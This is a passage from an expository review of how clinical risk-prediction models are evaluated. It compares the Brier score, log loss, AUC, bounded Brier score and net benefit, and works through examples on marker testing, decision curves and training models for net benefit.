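Log loss is also a sum of regrets, but each regret is first divided by c(1 − c), which multiplies it by 4 at a threshold of 50%, by 11 at 10% and by 101 at 1%. This spreads the weight evenly over the log-odds of the threshold instead of over the threshold itself, so thresholds from 1% to 10% get slightly more weight in total than those from 10% to 50%. In the Brier score they get less than a quarter as much. Log loss is therefore more relevant to decisions about statins or tamoxifen, where thresholds are a few per cent. But the weights are symmetrical,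 so thresholds from 90% to 99% count as much as those from 1% to 10%, although hardly anyone in preventive medicine needs them.

Schervish showed in 1989 that any strictly proper score is a weighted mixture of the losses from yes-or-no decisions at different thresholds. Researchers who choose a proper score are therefore also choosing weights for the thresholds, even if they chose the score only because it is proper. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, trace this way of writing scores to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues.

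### What the AUC averages

The weights in the Brier score and log loss may be unsuitable, but at least they are the same for every model. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, showed that this isn't true of the AUC. For a calibrated model,

AUC = 1 − average regret/(2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence))

where the average runs over the model's own predicted risks. If the model gives 30% of people a risk of 20%, then a threshold of 20% gets 30% of the weight. Applying the formula to tests A and B shows how odd this is.

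| | Predicted risks, used as thresholds | Weight | Regret | Average regret | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 2.7% | 37% | 0.024 | 0.063 | 0.65 |
| | 14.3% | 63% | 0.086 | | |
| Test B | 5.5% | 90.5% | 0.050 | 0.0495 | 0.725 |
| | 52.6% | 9.5% | 0.047 | | |

The AUC averages test A's regret mostly over doctors with a threshold of 14.3%, and test B's mostly over doctors with a threshold of 5.5%, even though the disease, the treatment and the doctors are the same in both rows. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights. How bad it is to miss a case depends on the medical problem, not on which test is used.

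Hand also points out that reversals like the one between A and B should be common, because researchers usually compare models that perform about equally well, and the ROC curves of such models tend to cross. Hand cites a study of ten data sets, only one of which had a classifier that was at least as good as all the others everywhere along the curve.

Hand's remedy is the H measure, an average of regret that uses the same weights for all classifiers. Researchers who have a view about the costs should use weights that reflect it, and also report a version with standard weights so that others can compare results. The standard weights Hand proposed follow a Beta(2,2) distribution, which peaks at 50%. They make the H measure consistent but not necessarily relevant, since thresholds between 5% and 20% get less than 10% of the weight, which is less than in the Brier score. *A better Beta for the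 H measure of classification performance* (2012) recommends different standard weights when events and nonevents are unequal in number. These peak at a threshold equal to the prevalence, so the prevalence of a disease again determines how much a missed case matters, as it does in the Youden index. They are also widely spread, with an average threshold of about 37% when the prevalence is 10%.

Flach and colleagues replied that Hand's result depends on assuming that users always choose the best cutoff for their costs. They assumed instead that a user's cutoff is the predicted risk of a randomly chosen person, and that the cost ratio is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The expected loss then falls linearly as the AUC rises, and the distribution of costs is the same for every model. The mathematics is right, but it assumes that a doctor who would accept 19 false positives per true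 positive chooses a cutoff in the same way as one who would accept only one. A doctor who knows the threshold has no reason to do this.

A later paper by the same three researchers, *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018), is more useful to an evaluator. It shows that several common measures each match one way of setting cutoffs, if all cost ratios are equally likely. Accuracy matches users who always set the cutoff at 50%. The Brier score matches users who set the cutoff equal to their cost ratio. The AUC matches users who ignore the predicted values and flag a share of people that grows in proportion to the relative cost of a missed event.

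In their example, a naive Bayes model has a better AUC than a decision tree (0.79 against 0.67) but a worse Brier score (0.33 against 0.24). The table shows the expected loss in each case.

| How users set the cutoff | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to the cost ratio | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| By the share of people flagged | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model ranks people well, but its probabilities are badly wrong. Anyone who uses those probabilities as they are is better off with the tree, while someone who uses only the ranking gets the lowest loss in the table from naive Bayes. So a high AUC with a poor Brier score is a reason to recalibrate a model before judging it, but doesn't justify using the model without recalibration, because patients and doctors who look up a predicted risk take it at face value.

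### Four cases against the Brier score

Because the Brier score is proper, some researchers have used it to decide which test or model doctors should use. Assel and colleagues looked for common situations in which it leads to the wrong choice. They imagined an event with a prevalence of 20% that is fatal unless doctors find it early, but easy to cure with a fairly harmless treatment. One example is cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes, which surgeons can remove. The right threshold is therefore low.

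The table compares two yes-or-no tests, three versions of a model with an AUC of 0.75, and the default strategies. The sensitive test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, and the specific test has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. The Brier scores of the tests and the default strategies count a positive result as a risk of 1 and a negative result as a risk of 0.

| Strategy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
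|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| Specific test | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Model, calibrated | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
| Model, risks too high | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.042 |
| Model, risks too low | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Treat no one | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sensitive test is much better than the other test at a threshold of 5%, but it has a worse Brier score. Part of the gap in Brier scores comes from treating test results as risks of 0 and 1. When Assel and colleagues instead used the event rate among people with each result, the scores were closer, at 0.139 and 0.117, but the sensitive test still scored worse.

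The Brier score misranks the default strategies even more clearly. For a deadly disease with a harmless cure, treating everyone is far better than treating no one, but it scores 0.8 while treating no one scores 0.2, and lower scores are supposed to be better.

The third comparison is between the tests and a model that overestimates risk. At a sensitivity of about 95%, the model's specificity is about 25%, half that of the sensitive test. At a 5% threshold, the sensitive test has the highest net benefit, followed by the model and then the specific test, but the specific test has the best Brier score.

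The last comparison is between a model that underestimates risk and one that overestimates it. Underestimating is the more dangerous mistake here, because it leaves people with a deadly disease untreated. The model that underestimates risk has the better Brier score but the lower net benefit at all three thresholds.

The problem also arises when the event is common. With a prevalence of 70% and a treatment so harmful that the threshold is 80%, the Brier score is better for a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% than for one with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Net benefit is higher for the more specific test, 0.44 against 0.39. Assel and colleagues found the same problem in a published comparison of rules for diagnosing Zika virus. A rule with a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 58% had a much worse Brier score than one with a sensitivity of 29% and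 a specificity of 97%.

These examples show that the Brier score is a poor guide to decisions at low thresholds. In the main example, the two tests have the same net benefit at a threshold of 20%, and the specific test is better above 20%, which is four fifths of the range that the Brier score averages over. The score ranks the tests correctly for doctors whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, but doctors' thresholds are not spread that way for any disease.

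### Averaging over plausible thresholds only

Flores and colleagues accept that the Brier score averages over irrelevant thresholds, and propose to leave those thresholds out. Their bounded Brier score averages regret only between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. The calculation is simple. Move any predicted risk below a up to a, and any risk above b down to b. Do the same to the outcomes, so that a nonevent becomes a and an event becomes b. Then

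bounded Brier score = (mean squared error of the limited risks − mean squared error of the limited outcomes)/(b − a)

Like the ordinary Brier score, this equals twice the average regret, but only over the chosen range.

Suppose the thresholds range from 5% to 20% and a person has the event. If the predicted risk was 50%, the penalty is (0.8² − 0.8²)/0.15 = 0, because everyone with a threshold in that range would have treated this person. If it was 12%, the penalty is (0.88² − 0.8²)/0.15, or about 0.90, because some of them would not have. Predictions of 1% and 4% both get the maximum penalty of 1.75, because none of them would have. The bounded score is therefore proper but not strictly proper, since the exact risk scores no better than another prediction that leads to the same decisions across the range.

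Analysts can choose the limits by the same reasoning they use to set the horizontal axis of a decision curve. Flores and colleagues argue that doctors can supply two limits more easily than the parameters of a Beta distribution, which require them to say how spread out the plausible thresholds are.

They recalculated the scores for the Assel comparison with limits of 5% and 20%. The sensitive test scored 0.12, the specific test 0.18, treating everyone 0.20 and treating no one 0.35. This order makes much more sense than the one from the full Brier score, which puts the specific test first and treating no one second. But the average still hides differences between doctors. One with a threshold of 5% would do much better by treating everyone than by using the specific test, while treating everyone has no net benefit at 20%. A bounded score makes the average relevant, but anyone who knows their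 own threshold should still look at the decision curve.

Flores and colleagues then applied the score to a real dispute over the risk threshold for drugs that prevent breast cancer. They used data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium and a threshold range of 1.66% to 3%, which covers the thresholds in common use. Two models were logistic regressions, one with breast density as a predictor and one without. The other two used XGBoost, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees, and they tuned one of these to a threshold of 2% during training.

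| Model | AUC | Brier score | Log loss | Bounded Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 |
| Logistic regression with breast density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost tuned to 2% | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 |

The tuned model was the worst of the four on the full Brier score and log loss, but the best over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. Its regret rises steeply at higher thresholds, which dominate the full scores even though no woman considering tamoxifen would use them. Yet another model, the logistic regression with breast density, had the highest AUC. Flores and colleagues report that the tuned model remains the best after moderate changes to the range's limits.

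The bounded scores in the table are tiny, apparently because they are totals over a narrow range rather than averages. Dividing them by the width of the range and by two gives an average regret of about 0.020 for the tuned model and 0.025 for the others. In net benefit, the tuned model's advantage is 4 or 5 true positives per 1,000 women. Because this is one data set and all four models rank women poorly, the example is better evidence that the choice of measure matters than that the tuned model is worth using.

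### Why not average net benefit?

Average net benefit between thresholds of 5% and 20%, taken from the area under the decision curve, can disagree with average regret over the same range because the two averages hold different quantities constant as the threshold changes. Net benefit counts every true positive as 1, so averaging it assumes that the benefit B is the same for everybody and only the harm H varies. Averaging regret assumes that B + H is the same at every threshold.

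The second assumption is right in the example of the pill that prevents a quarter of heart attacks. Its benefit was 23 units and its harm 2, which add up to 25, the harm of the heart attacks it prevents. For a patient who minds the side effects twice as much, the harm is 4 and the benefit is 21, so the total is still 25. Regret is therefore the right thing to average when patients are considering one treatment and differ only in how much they mind it. Flores and colleagues make the same point about prostate cancer, where patients may agree about the value of survival but not about living with the side effects of treatment.

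The total of benefit and harm changes if the treatments differ. The better pill prevented 40% of heart attacks, so its benefit and harm add up to 40, and missing an event at its threshold does more harm than the average of regrets assumes. Millard and colleagues give a similar example, in which doctors offer lifestyle advice at a low risk of heart disease and add statins at a higher one. Averaging regret with equal weights would be right only if adding the statins prevented no further disease. The assumption behind averaging net benefit also holds only in special cases, for instance if a more effective drug for brittle bones costs just enough extra to cancel out its advantage. Millard and colleagues therefore recommend working out the costs from the situation in which people will use the model. They add that this is unnecessary when one model is best at every relevant threshold.

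### What the AUC is good for

Hand's criticism applies to the AUC as a measure of decisions. Flach and colleagues point out that the AUC is coherent as a measure of ranking, because that interpretation is the same for every model. Van Calster and colleagues go further. They see no grounds for calling the AUC misleading, since its meaning is clear, and they recommend reporting it for every model. This is a fair defence of the measure, but not of many conclusions that people draw from it. The doctor who chose test B for its AUC was right that it ranks patients better, but better ranking does not guarantee better decisions.

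In some decisions, ranking is all that matters. Suppose a hospital has K intensive-care beds and more than K patients who would benefit from one. Doctors can't apply a threshold to each patient separately, because giving a bed to one patient means refusing it to another. If E patients have the event and the model picks K patients, TP of them correctly, there are K − TP false positives and E − TP false negatives. The total regret is

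c(K − TP) + (1 − c)(E − TP) = cK + (1 − c)E − TP

K, E and c are the same for every model, so the best model is the one with the most true positives among its top K, whatever the cost ratio. Flores and colleagues note that net benefit, positive predictive value and sensitivity all rank the models the same way here.

If the number of beds varies or nobody knows it yet, the evaluator needs an average over different values of K, and this is where the AUC comes in. Hand shows that if every share of the population, from nobody to everybody, is equally likely to be selected, then

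average sensitivity = prevalence/2 + (1 − prevalence) × AUC

For the two tests at the start of this section, this gives 64% for A and 70% for B. The test with the higher AUC is therefore the right one for somebody who has no idea how many patients there will be room for.

Few services are that uncertain. With room for 100 patients in 1,000, choosing by test B would find about 50 of the 100 events, and choosing by test A only about 14. With room for 630, A would find 90 and B about 80. A manager who expects between 50 and 150 places should compare the models' sensitivity over that range, just as a doctor should look only at plausible thresholds. The argument also fails if there are more places than patients who would benefit, because filling every place would then do harm and the threshold would matter again.

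### Partial AUC and the precision-recall area

Some researchers have tried to fix the AUC's problems by measuring only part of the ROC curve or by using a different curve. The partial AUC includes only the part where sensitivity, or specificity, is above some minimum. If a screening programme must find at least 90% of cancers, for example, the part of the curve below 90% sensitivity seems irrelevant.

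Van Calster and colleagues object that a minimum sensitivity does not account for benefits and harms. The threshold that produces a sensitivity of 90% depends on the model and the population, and may be one that no doctor would accept. For example, requiring 90% sensitivity excludes test B, although B has a higher net benefit than test A for everyone with a threshold above 7.5%. At a threshold of 20%, A is worse than treating nobody.

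The partial AUC also lacks the simple interpretation of the full AUC. Van Calster and colleagues calculated a partial AUC of 0.14 for ADNEX, leaving out sensitivities below 80%. To interpret this value, a reader has to know that the maximum is 0.2. The partial AUC averages specificity over a range of sensitivities, and Flores and colleagues see no reason to weight each value in such a range equally.

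The precision-recall curve plots positive predictive value (precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every threshold. Its advocates recommend the area under it when events are rare, because they think the AUC then makes models look better than they are. When few people have the event, a model can have a high AUC and a low positive predictive value. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the two areas differ because they measure different things, not because the AUC exaggerates performance. Rarity also doesn't determine how much harm a wrong prediction does. A rare disease may be deadly or trivial, and the precision-recall area would be the same.

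The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on prevalence, so a value from a specialist hospital can't be compared with one from a general clinic. For a model that ranks people at random, the area is about equal to the prevalence, whereas the AUC is 0.5 at any prevalence. The area leaves out true negatives too. This makes sense in document retrieval, where precision and recall come from, because users don't care how many irrelevant documents they never see. In medicine, true negatives matter because they are often healthy people who have avoided an operation.

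Flores and colleagues also derived a version of the AUC that is limited to a range of thresholds instead of a range of sensitivities. For a calibrated model, this version is linked to average regret within that range, so it is easier to justify than the usual partial AUC. They still advise against it and prefer the bounded Brier score, because the model's predictions determine the weight of each threshold within the range.

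## Which measure to use at each stage of building a model

Net benefit shows whether people should act on a finished model. A developer who is still choosing predictors may not know which decisions the model will serve or what the thresholds will be. The most useful measure at that stage detects any information a predictor carries, wherever on the risk scale it lies. Thresholds, harms and costs matter later, when deciding whether the predictor is worth collecting.

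### Does a candidate predictor carry information?

Suppose a hospital has a model with age and blood pressure, and researchers want to know whether a blood marker adds anything. They fit the model with and without the marker and compare the likelihoods, which are the probabilities that the two models give to the outcomes that actually happened. The log-likelihood is minus the log loss times the number of people, so

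likelihood ratio statistic = 2 × number of people × drop in log loss

The two-risk model had a log loss of 0.265, compared with 0.325 for a model that gives everyone the prevalence as their risk. With 1,000 people, the likelihood ratio statistic is 2 × 1,000 × 0.060, or 120. A useless marker that adds one coefficient gives a statistic above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 120 is very strong evidence that the marker predicts the outcome. The Wald test, which divides the marker's coefficient by its standard error, usually gives nearly the same answer.

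Many researchers then run another test, to see whether the AUC rose, and the two results often disagree. In a model of coronary heart disease, the blood protein interleukin 6 was significant (P = 0.03), but the rise in AUC from 0.773 to 0.783 was not. In a model of high-grade prostate cancer, body mass index had a P value of 0.001, but the rise in AUC from 0.718 to 0.725 had a P value of 0.6. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) gives both examples and argues that both tests check whether the marker adds information about the outcome beyond the existing predictors.

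Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2012), in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, turned this argument into a proof. Let r be a person's accurate risk given the old predictors, and s the accurate risk given the old predictors and the marker. Among people with the same old predictors, s averages out to r, and it follows that

IDI = average of (s − r)² ÷ (prevalence × (1 − prevalence))

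A square is never negative, so the IDI is zero only if the marker changes nobody's risk, which means its coefficient is zero. The proof for the AUC uses the fact that accurate risks based on all the predictors give the highest possible sensitivity at every false positive rate. The new ROC curve therefore never falls below the old one, and the areas can be equal only if the curves coincide. The decision curve as a whole is also unchanged only if the marker's coefficient is zero. However, a marker can add plenty of information and still leave net benefit unchanged at a single threshold, such as 10%.

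Pepe and colleagues extend the result to the category-free NRI, but it does not hold for every marker there. Suppose half of a population has a risk of 80% and the other half 20%. A marker identifies a tenth of the high-risk half as certain to have the event and a tenth of the low-risk half as certain not to. The new risks are 100% and 78% in the high-risk half, and 0% and 22% in the low-risk half. These risks are accurate, and the AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.82. However, risks rise for only 30% of events and for 70% of nonevents, so the category-free NRI is −0.8. A test of that index could therefore reject a marker that had already passed a valid test.

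The DeLong test, the usual test for comparing AUCs, is redundant and also performs badly when used to test whether a new marker improves a model. Vickers and colleagues simulated 2,000 studies of 500 people for each of many combinations of predictors. When the new marker was useless, the likelihood ratio test was significant about 5% of the time, the correct rate, and the DeLong test less than 1% of the time. When the marker's mean was 0.3 standard deviations higher in people who had the event, the likelihood ratio test detected it in about 91% of studies. The DeLong test detected it in 58% if the old predictor was useless, and in only 36% if the old predictor was as strong as the new one. Researchers who require both tests to be significant will therefore miss many predictive markers, especially when they already have a good model.

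The same thing happened in real data on 284 patients who might have had a narrowed kidney artery. Pepe and colleagues added serum creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, to a model with age, body mass index and a sound that doctors can hear over the abdomen. The P value was below 0.001 for the coefficient and 0.014 for the AUC. When they weakened the marker by adding random noise, the P values rose to 0.009 for the coefficient and 0.12 for the AUC.

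Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, object that the problem is how people use the DeLong test, not the AUC. The test is meant to compare two finished models on new people, but the simulations used it to compare models on the same people used to fit them. For finished models, its error rate was close to 5%. Chen and colleagues also describe an F test of the AUC that accounts for the fitting. When they added a useless marker to 15 existing predictors, in samples with 30 events and 60 nonevents, the F test gave false positives 5% of the time and the likelihood ratio test 10% of the time. With four times as many events and nonevents, the likelihood ratio test's error rate fell to about 6%, and the two tests detected a useful marker equally well.

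This is a fair defence of the AUC, but it doesn't justify a second test. The F test assumes normally distributed predictors, and its null hypothesis is equivalent to that of the likelihood ratio test, so it is an alternative for small samples rather than an extra check. For most studies the likelihood ratio test is the practical choice, and Cook also puts it first.

One test is enough only if the researchers planned to test that marker. If they screen 200 useless markers, about ten will pass at the 5% level. Steyerberg warns that picking markers from a large set by their strength in one study leads to overoptimistic expectations. The old model must also be roughly right. If risk rises steeply after 70 but the model uses a straight line for age, a marker that only tracks old age can be significant because it makes up for the misfit. Pepe and colleagues accept that comparing AUCs in separate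 test data may then be better than testing the coefficient, though they would prefer that researchers repair the model.

### Comparing models before the thresholds are known

The likelihood ratio test works only when one model contains all the predictors of the other. To compare models with different predictors, Cook recommends the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which penalise the log-likelihood for each coefficient. On the scale of the likelihood ratio statistic, the penalty per coefficient is 2 for the AIC and the natural logarithm of the number of people for the BIC, which is 6.9 for 1,000 people. An extra predictor with a statistic of 5 would therefore stay in the model under the AIC but not under the BIC. Neither criterion suits machine learning models, which have no simple count of coefficients. Developers can instead compare the log loss of these models in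 people whose data they did not use for fitting.

Net benefit is a poor guide at this stage, partly because the thresholds may be unknown. Net benefit at one threshold also takes into account only whether each prediction lies above or below that threshold. If a change to the model raises the predicted risk for somebody with cancer from 15% to 60%, the log loss improves a lot, but net benefit at 10% doesn't change.

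In the kidney data, a developer who kept only predictors with a clearly positive gain in net benefit would have dropped creatinine, despite strong evidence that it carries information. At a threshold of 25%, which means accepting three unneeded invasive X-ray examinations for each narrowed artery found, adding creatinine raised net benefit from 0.064 to 0.086, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.006 to 0.051. The interval for the gain in AUC, 0.01 to 0.08, excluded zero, and the coefficient's P value was below 0.001. All three results come from the same 284 patients, 67 of whom had the disease.

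Log loss gives weight to thresholds nobody uses. This weakness matters less early on, when the aim is to avoid losing useful predictors. But the model with the best log loss is only a strong candidate, because a model with slightly worse log loss may lead to better decisions at a threshold of 5%.

The model also has to be calibrated before measuring how much it improves decisions. Pepe and colleagues call it unethical to calculate a person's risk with a model known to be poorly calibrated, and they advise first recalibrating the models with and without the new predictor to the study population. Otherwise the new predictor may get credit for correcting an error that simple recalibration would have removed. At this stage, the AUC is useful for describing how well each model ranks people.

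### Is the predictor worth measuring?

A predictor that improves the log loss may still not be worth measuring, because the test costs money and patients have to undergo it. It is worth measuring if the gain in net benefit exceeds the test harm, which is the reciprocal of the largest number of tests that people would accept to find one more event.

*Decision curve analysis for quantifying the additional benefit of a new marker* applies this reasoning to patients with chest pain who may have coronary artery disease. Doctors must decide who should have cardiac catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. One model uses age and sex, and the other adds cholesterol. Reasonable risk thresholds for the procedure range from about 15% for a young, healthy patient to about 35% for an old, sick one.

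| Threshold | Gain in net benefit | Catheterizations avoided per 100 patients | Cholesterol tests per catheterization avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.0005 | 0.31 | 323 |
| 25% | 0.0068 | 2.04 | 49 |
| 30% | 0.0171 | 3.99 | 25 |
| 35% | 0.0183 | 3.40 | 29 |

The gain is tiny at a 15% threshold because about two thirds of these patients had the disease, so nearly everyone's predicted risk is above it with either model. Even so, doing over 300 cholesterol tests for each catheterization avoided is probably worthwhile, since the test is cheap and many patients already have a recent result.

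An MRI scan with the same gain would be harder to justify. Suppose doctors would do at most 40 scans to avoid one catheterization. The test harm is then 1/40, or 2.5 catheterizations per 100 patients. Subtracting this from the third column gives a loss of 2.2 per 100 at a threshold of 15%, a loss of 0.5 at 25%, and gains of 1.5 at 30% and 0.9 at 35%. The scan would be worth doing only for patients with thresholds of about 30% or more. Doctors could not work any of this out from an increase in AUC or R², the proportion of variation a model explains.

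For creatinine, the gain of 0.022 means about 45 blood tests for each net true positive, or about 15 for each unneeded X-ray examination avoided. That makes a routine test well worth doing, but the confidence interval for the gain included zero. Pepe and colleagues say that researchers should not respond by testing again for "no improvement", since the test of the coefficient has already answered that question. They should estimate the size of the gain and, if they want a test, use the smallest worthwhile improvement as the null hypothesis. The test harm is a natural choice for that minimum. If doctors would do up to 500 creatinine tests to find one more narrowed artery, the minimum is 1/500, or 0.002. The estimated gain is 11 times as large, but the confidence interval also includes gains below the minimum.

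### Three markers for testicular cancer

After chemotherapy for testicular cancer that has spread, a mass often remains at the back of the abdomen. It may contain tumour, which surgeons should remove, or only dead and scarred tissue, which there is no benefit in removing. *Resection of residual retroperitoneal masses in testicular cancer* (Steyerberg, Keizer and colleagues, 1996) examined surgeons' policies for deciding when to operate, using data from 544 patients who had had the operation. Most policies used a size cutoff of 10 or 20 millimetres. They usually caught more than 90% of the tumours, but also led to surgery for 37% to 87% of the patients with benign tissue.

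*Assessing the incremental value of diagnostic and prognostic markers* (Steyerberg, Pencina and colleagues, 2012) used data from 544 patients to test whether alpha-fetoprotein (AFP), human chorionic gonadotropin (HCG) and lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), three blood markers, would improve on the standard clinical predictors. The answer depended on the measure used. The threshold for surgery was 20%, which means accepting four unneeded operations for each tumour removed.

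| Measure | Markers it favoured |
|---|---|
| AUC and R² | LDH and AFP |
| NRI | AFP, HCG and LDH |
| Net benefit at 20% | HCG |

A developer who chose markers by AUC or R² would have included LDH and AFP but left out HCG, the only marker that looked likely to improve decisions about surgery. Choosing by NRI would have added HCG, but also two markers with no apparent benefit at the 20% threshold. Only choosing by net benefit would have added HCG alone.

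An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of 1,000 patients have a 70% risk of tumour and the other half have a 25% risk. Marker A splits the 70% group into halves with risks of 90% and 50%. Marker B splits the 25% group into halves with risks of 40% and 10%.

| | No marker | Marker A | Marker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.726 | 0.776 | 0.763 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.587 | 0.536 | 0.555 |
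| Category-free NRI | – | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Net benefit at 20% | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.375 |

Marker A is better on the AUC, log loss and the NRI, but at a 20% threshold it changes nobody's treatment, because every patient's risk is above 20% with or without it. Marker B identifies 250 patients with a 10% risk. Sparing them surgery avoids 225 unneeded operations and misses 25 tumours, which is worthwhile because a 20% threshold counts one missed tumour as equal to four unneeded operations. If everyone is tested, it takes 32 tests to gain one net true positive. Doctors could halve this by testing only the patients whose risk is 25% before the test, since the result cannot change the decision for the others.

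Vickers and colleagues recommend assessing a marker's significance first, then the increase in AUC, and then the effect on decisions. This order is sensible as long as a marker isn't dropped for adding too little to the AUC. In the testicular cancer data, dropping markers for that reason could have eliminated HCG before anyone calculated its net benefit.

These results are not enough reason to discard LDH and AFP. Net benefit at a single threshold is noisy, and the ranking of three markers in 544 patients could change in another sample. Marker A also becomes useful to a patient who would accept surgery only if the risk were at least 60%. When tests are this cheap, a predictor that clearly improves the model's likelihood can stay in the model, and its net benefit at the 20% threshold matters mainly if someone proposes to stop or start measuring it. The decision to include an expensive scan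 should depend on its net benefit.

### A gain of two in ten thousand

A predictor can pass the likelihood ratio test and still change hardly any decisions. *Precision cardiovascular risk prediction in type 1 diabetes* (April 2026) covers 44,212 people from Belgium, Spain and a registry for Germany and neighbouring countries. The researchers started with a model based on standard risk factors, such as age, smoking and blood pressure. They then added each person's probabilities of belonging to several risk profiles, for example people whose blood glucose is higher than expected for their weight.

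The likelihood ratio test was significant for only some groups and outcomes. The profiles improved the prediction of heart attack, stroke or death among the Spanish men, for example, and of eye disease among women in the German-led registry. With so many combinations of country, sex and outcome, one or two significant results could easily be due to chance.

At a threshold of 10%, using the profiles added 2 correct interventions per 10,000 Spanish men. That cohort had 9,469 men, so the gain is equivalent to about two correct interventions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

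The paper also reports that 5,746 unnecessary interventions were avoided per 10,000 people. This figure most likely compares the whole model with treating everybody, in which case the ordinary risk factors would account for nearly all of it. It cannot be the gain of 2 true positives in other units, because at a 10% threshold those are worth 18 avoided interventions. The 4 true positives and 37 avoided interventions that the paper quotes from an earlier study of the general population do match. The figure cannot be a further gain from the profiles either, because net benefit already counts every avoided intervention. A reader who took the 2 and the 5,746 together would wrongly conclude that the profiles spare more than half of the men an unnecessary treatment.

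The researchers argue that even small gains can matter across a population, and that the profiles mostly use measurements doctors already take. The test harm is indeed close to zero, but it would take about 5,000 assessments to gain one net true positive, and for each one somebody has to measure the waist-to-hip ratio, enter the results in a calculator and explain the profile to the patient.

### Training the model for the decision

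So far, the developer has fitted a model to predict accurate probabilities and applied the threshold afterwards. Another approach is to use the threshold during training and search directly for the model with the highest net benefit.

The argument for keeping the two steps apart is that an accurate probability can be used with any threshold. In a 2022 study of statin decisions, *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Pfohl and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that included fairness goals. Adding fairness goals usually gave no group of patients more net benefit than ordinary training followed by a well-chosen threshold. They concluded that developers should concentrate on calibrated models that predict well for everyone. The study tested fairness goals rather than net benefit as a training target, so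 it is only indirect evidence on the dispute.

Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an interpretable risk scoring system for maximizing decision net benefit*, instead train the model for net benefit. They report that Vickers and others suggested in 2025 that this might produce more useful models, and called for research on when to do it. Their method builds a scoring system whose points people can add up by hand. It searches for whole-number points, usually from −10 to 10 for each predictor, and for a cutoff at each threshold. It chooses these to maximise a weighted sum of the net benefits at all the selected thresholds, minus a small penalty for each predictor used.

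In one of their examples, a scoring model predicts which of 150,000 borrowers will fall seriously behind on their payments. A past late payment adds 9 points, and each 10% of available credit in use adds 1. Having at least eight loans or credit lines adds 1, having a property loan subtracts 1, and being 52 or older subtracts 2. A 40-year-old who has paid late before and is using 30% of the available credit scores 12, which corresponds to a 14% risk. A lender with a threshold of 10% would look more closely at anyone with 10 points or more.

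Chi and Birbil used ten-fold cross-validation to compare their method with six alternatives, including logistic regression and XGBoost, on eight public data sets. The data sets ranged in size from 250 companies at risk of bankruptcy to 32,561 adults classified by income, and others covered heart disease, breast tumours, poisonous mushrooms and spam. Across the data sets, neither the AUC nor the average net benefit differed significantly between the new method and the standard ones. The new method was significantly better calibrated than XGBoost and lasso regression, which shrinks coefficients to limit overfitting. It also used fewer predictors than logistic regression. In the income data, its AUC was 0.880, compared with 0.891 for logistic regression and 0.894 for XGBoost.

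The method gives short, well-calibrated scores, but training for net benefit did not detectably increase it. The comparison was not a strong test of the idea, because the training target gave equal weight to thresholds from 0% to 90% in steps of ten points, and most decisions involve a much narrower range. There is little reason to expect training for all thresholds at once to work better than training for accurate probabilities.

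A developer can get part of the advantage of direct training without using it. Chi and Birbil prove that correcting groups whose predicted risks fall in the wrong band can raise a model's average net benefit in the training data. Suppose people with predicted risks between 10% and 20% turn out to have an event rate of 25%. Moving them up to 20% improves decisions at that threshold, because their event rate is above it. This correction is a form of recalibration and works on any model.

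#### When direct training can win

Recalibration normally keeps people in the same order, so it cannot fix a wrong ranking near the threshold. In the following invented population of 1,000, a logistic regression gives one coefficient to pain and one to bleeding, but having both raises risk by much more than the sum of their separate effects.

| Symptoms | People | Events | Actual risk | Risk from the regression |
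|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 400 | 24 | 6% | 4% |
| Pain only | 400 | 48 | 12% | 14% |
| Bleeding only | 100 | 8 | 8% | 16% |
| Both | 100 | 51 | 51% | 43% |

At a threshold of 10%, the right policy is to treat everyone with pain and no one else. The regression also flags people who have only bleeding, and it ranks them above people who have only pain. Recalibration that preserves this order can at best give both groups a risk of about 11%, so doctors would still treat both. Training at the 10% threshold could find a better rule, such as giving two points for pain and one for bleeding, and treating people with two or more points. This rule would raise net benefit from 0.052 to 0.054, the equivalent of about 2 more true positives per 1,000 people.

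Direct training is therefore most promising when the model's form is wrong, the threshold is fixed and data are plentiful. But a developer who notices the wrong form can also add a term for the combination of pain and bleeding to the regression, which gives the right risk for all four groups and so the right decision at every threshold.

#### When accurate probabilities can win

The two-step approach has an advantage in small samples because net benefit uses so little of each person's data. Even with 1,000 people, direct training could easily go wrong in the example above. Of the 100 people with only bleeding, 8 would have the event on average, but in about one sample in six, more than 10 would have it by chance. A model trained directly at the 10% threshold would then flag everyone in this group, as the regression did.

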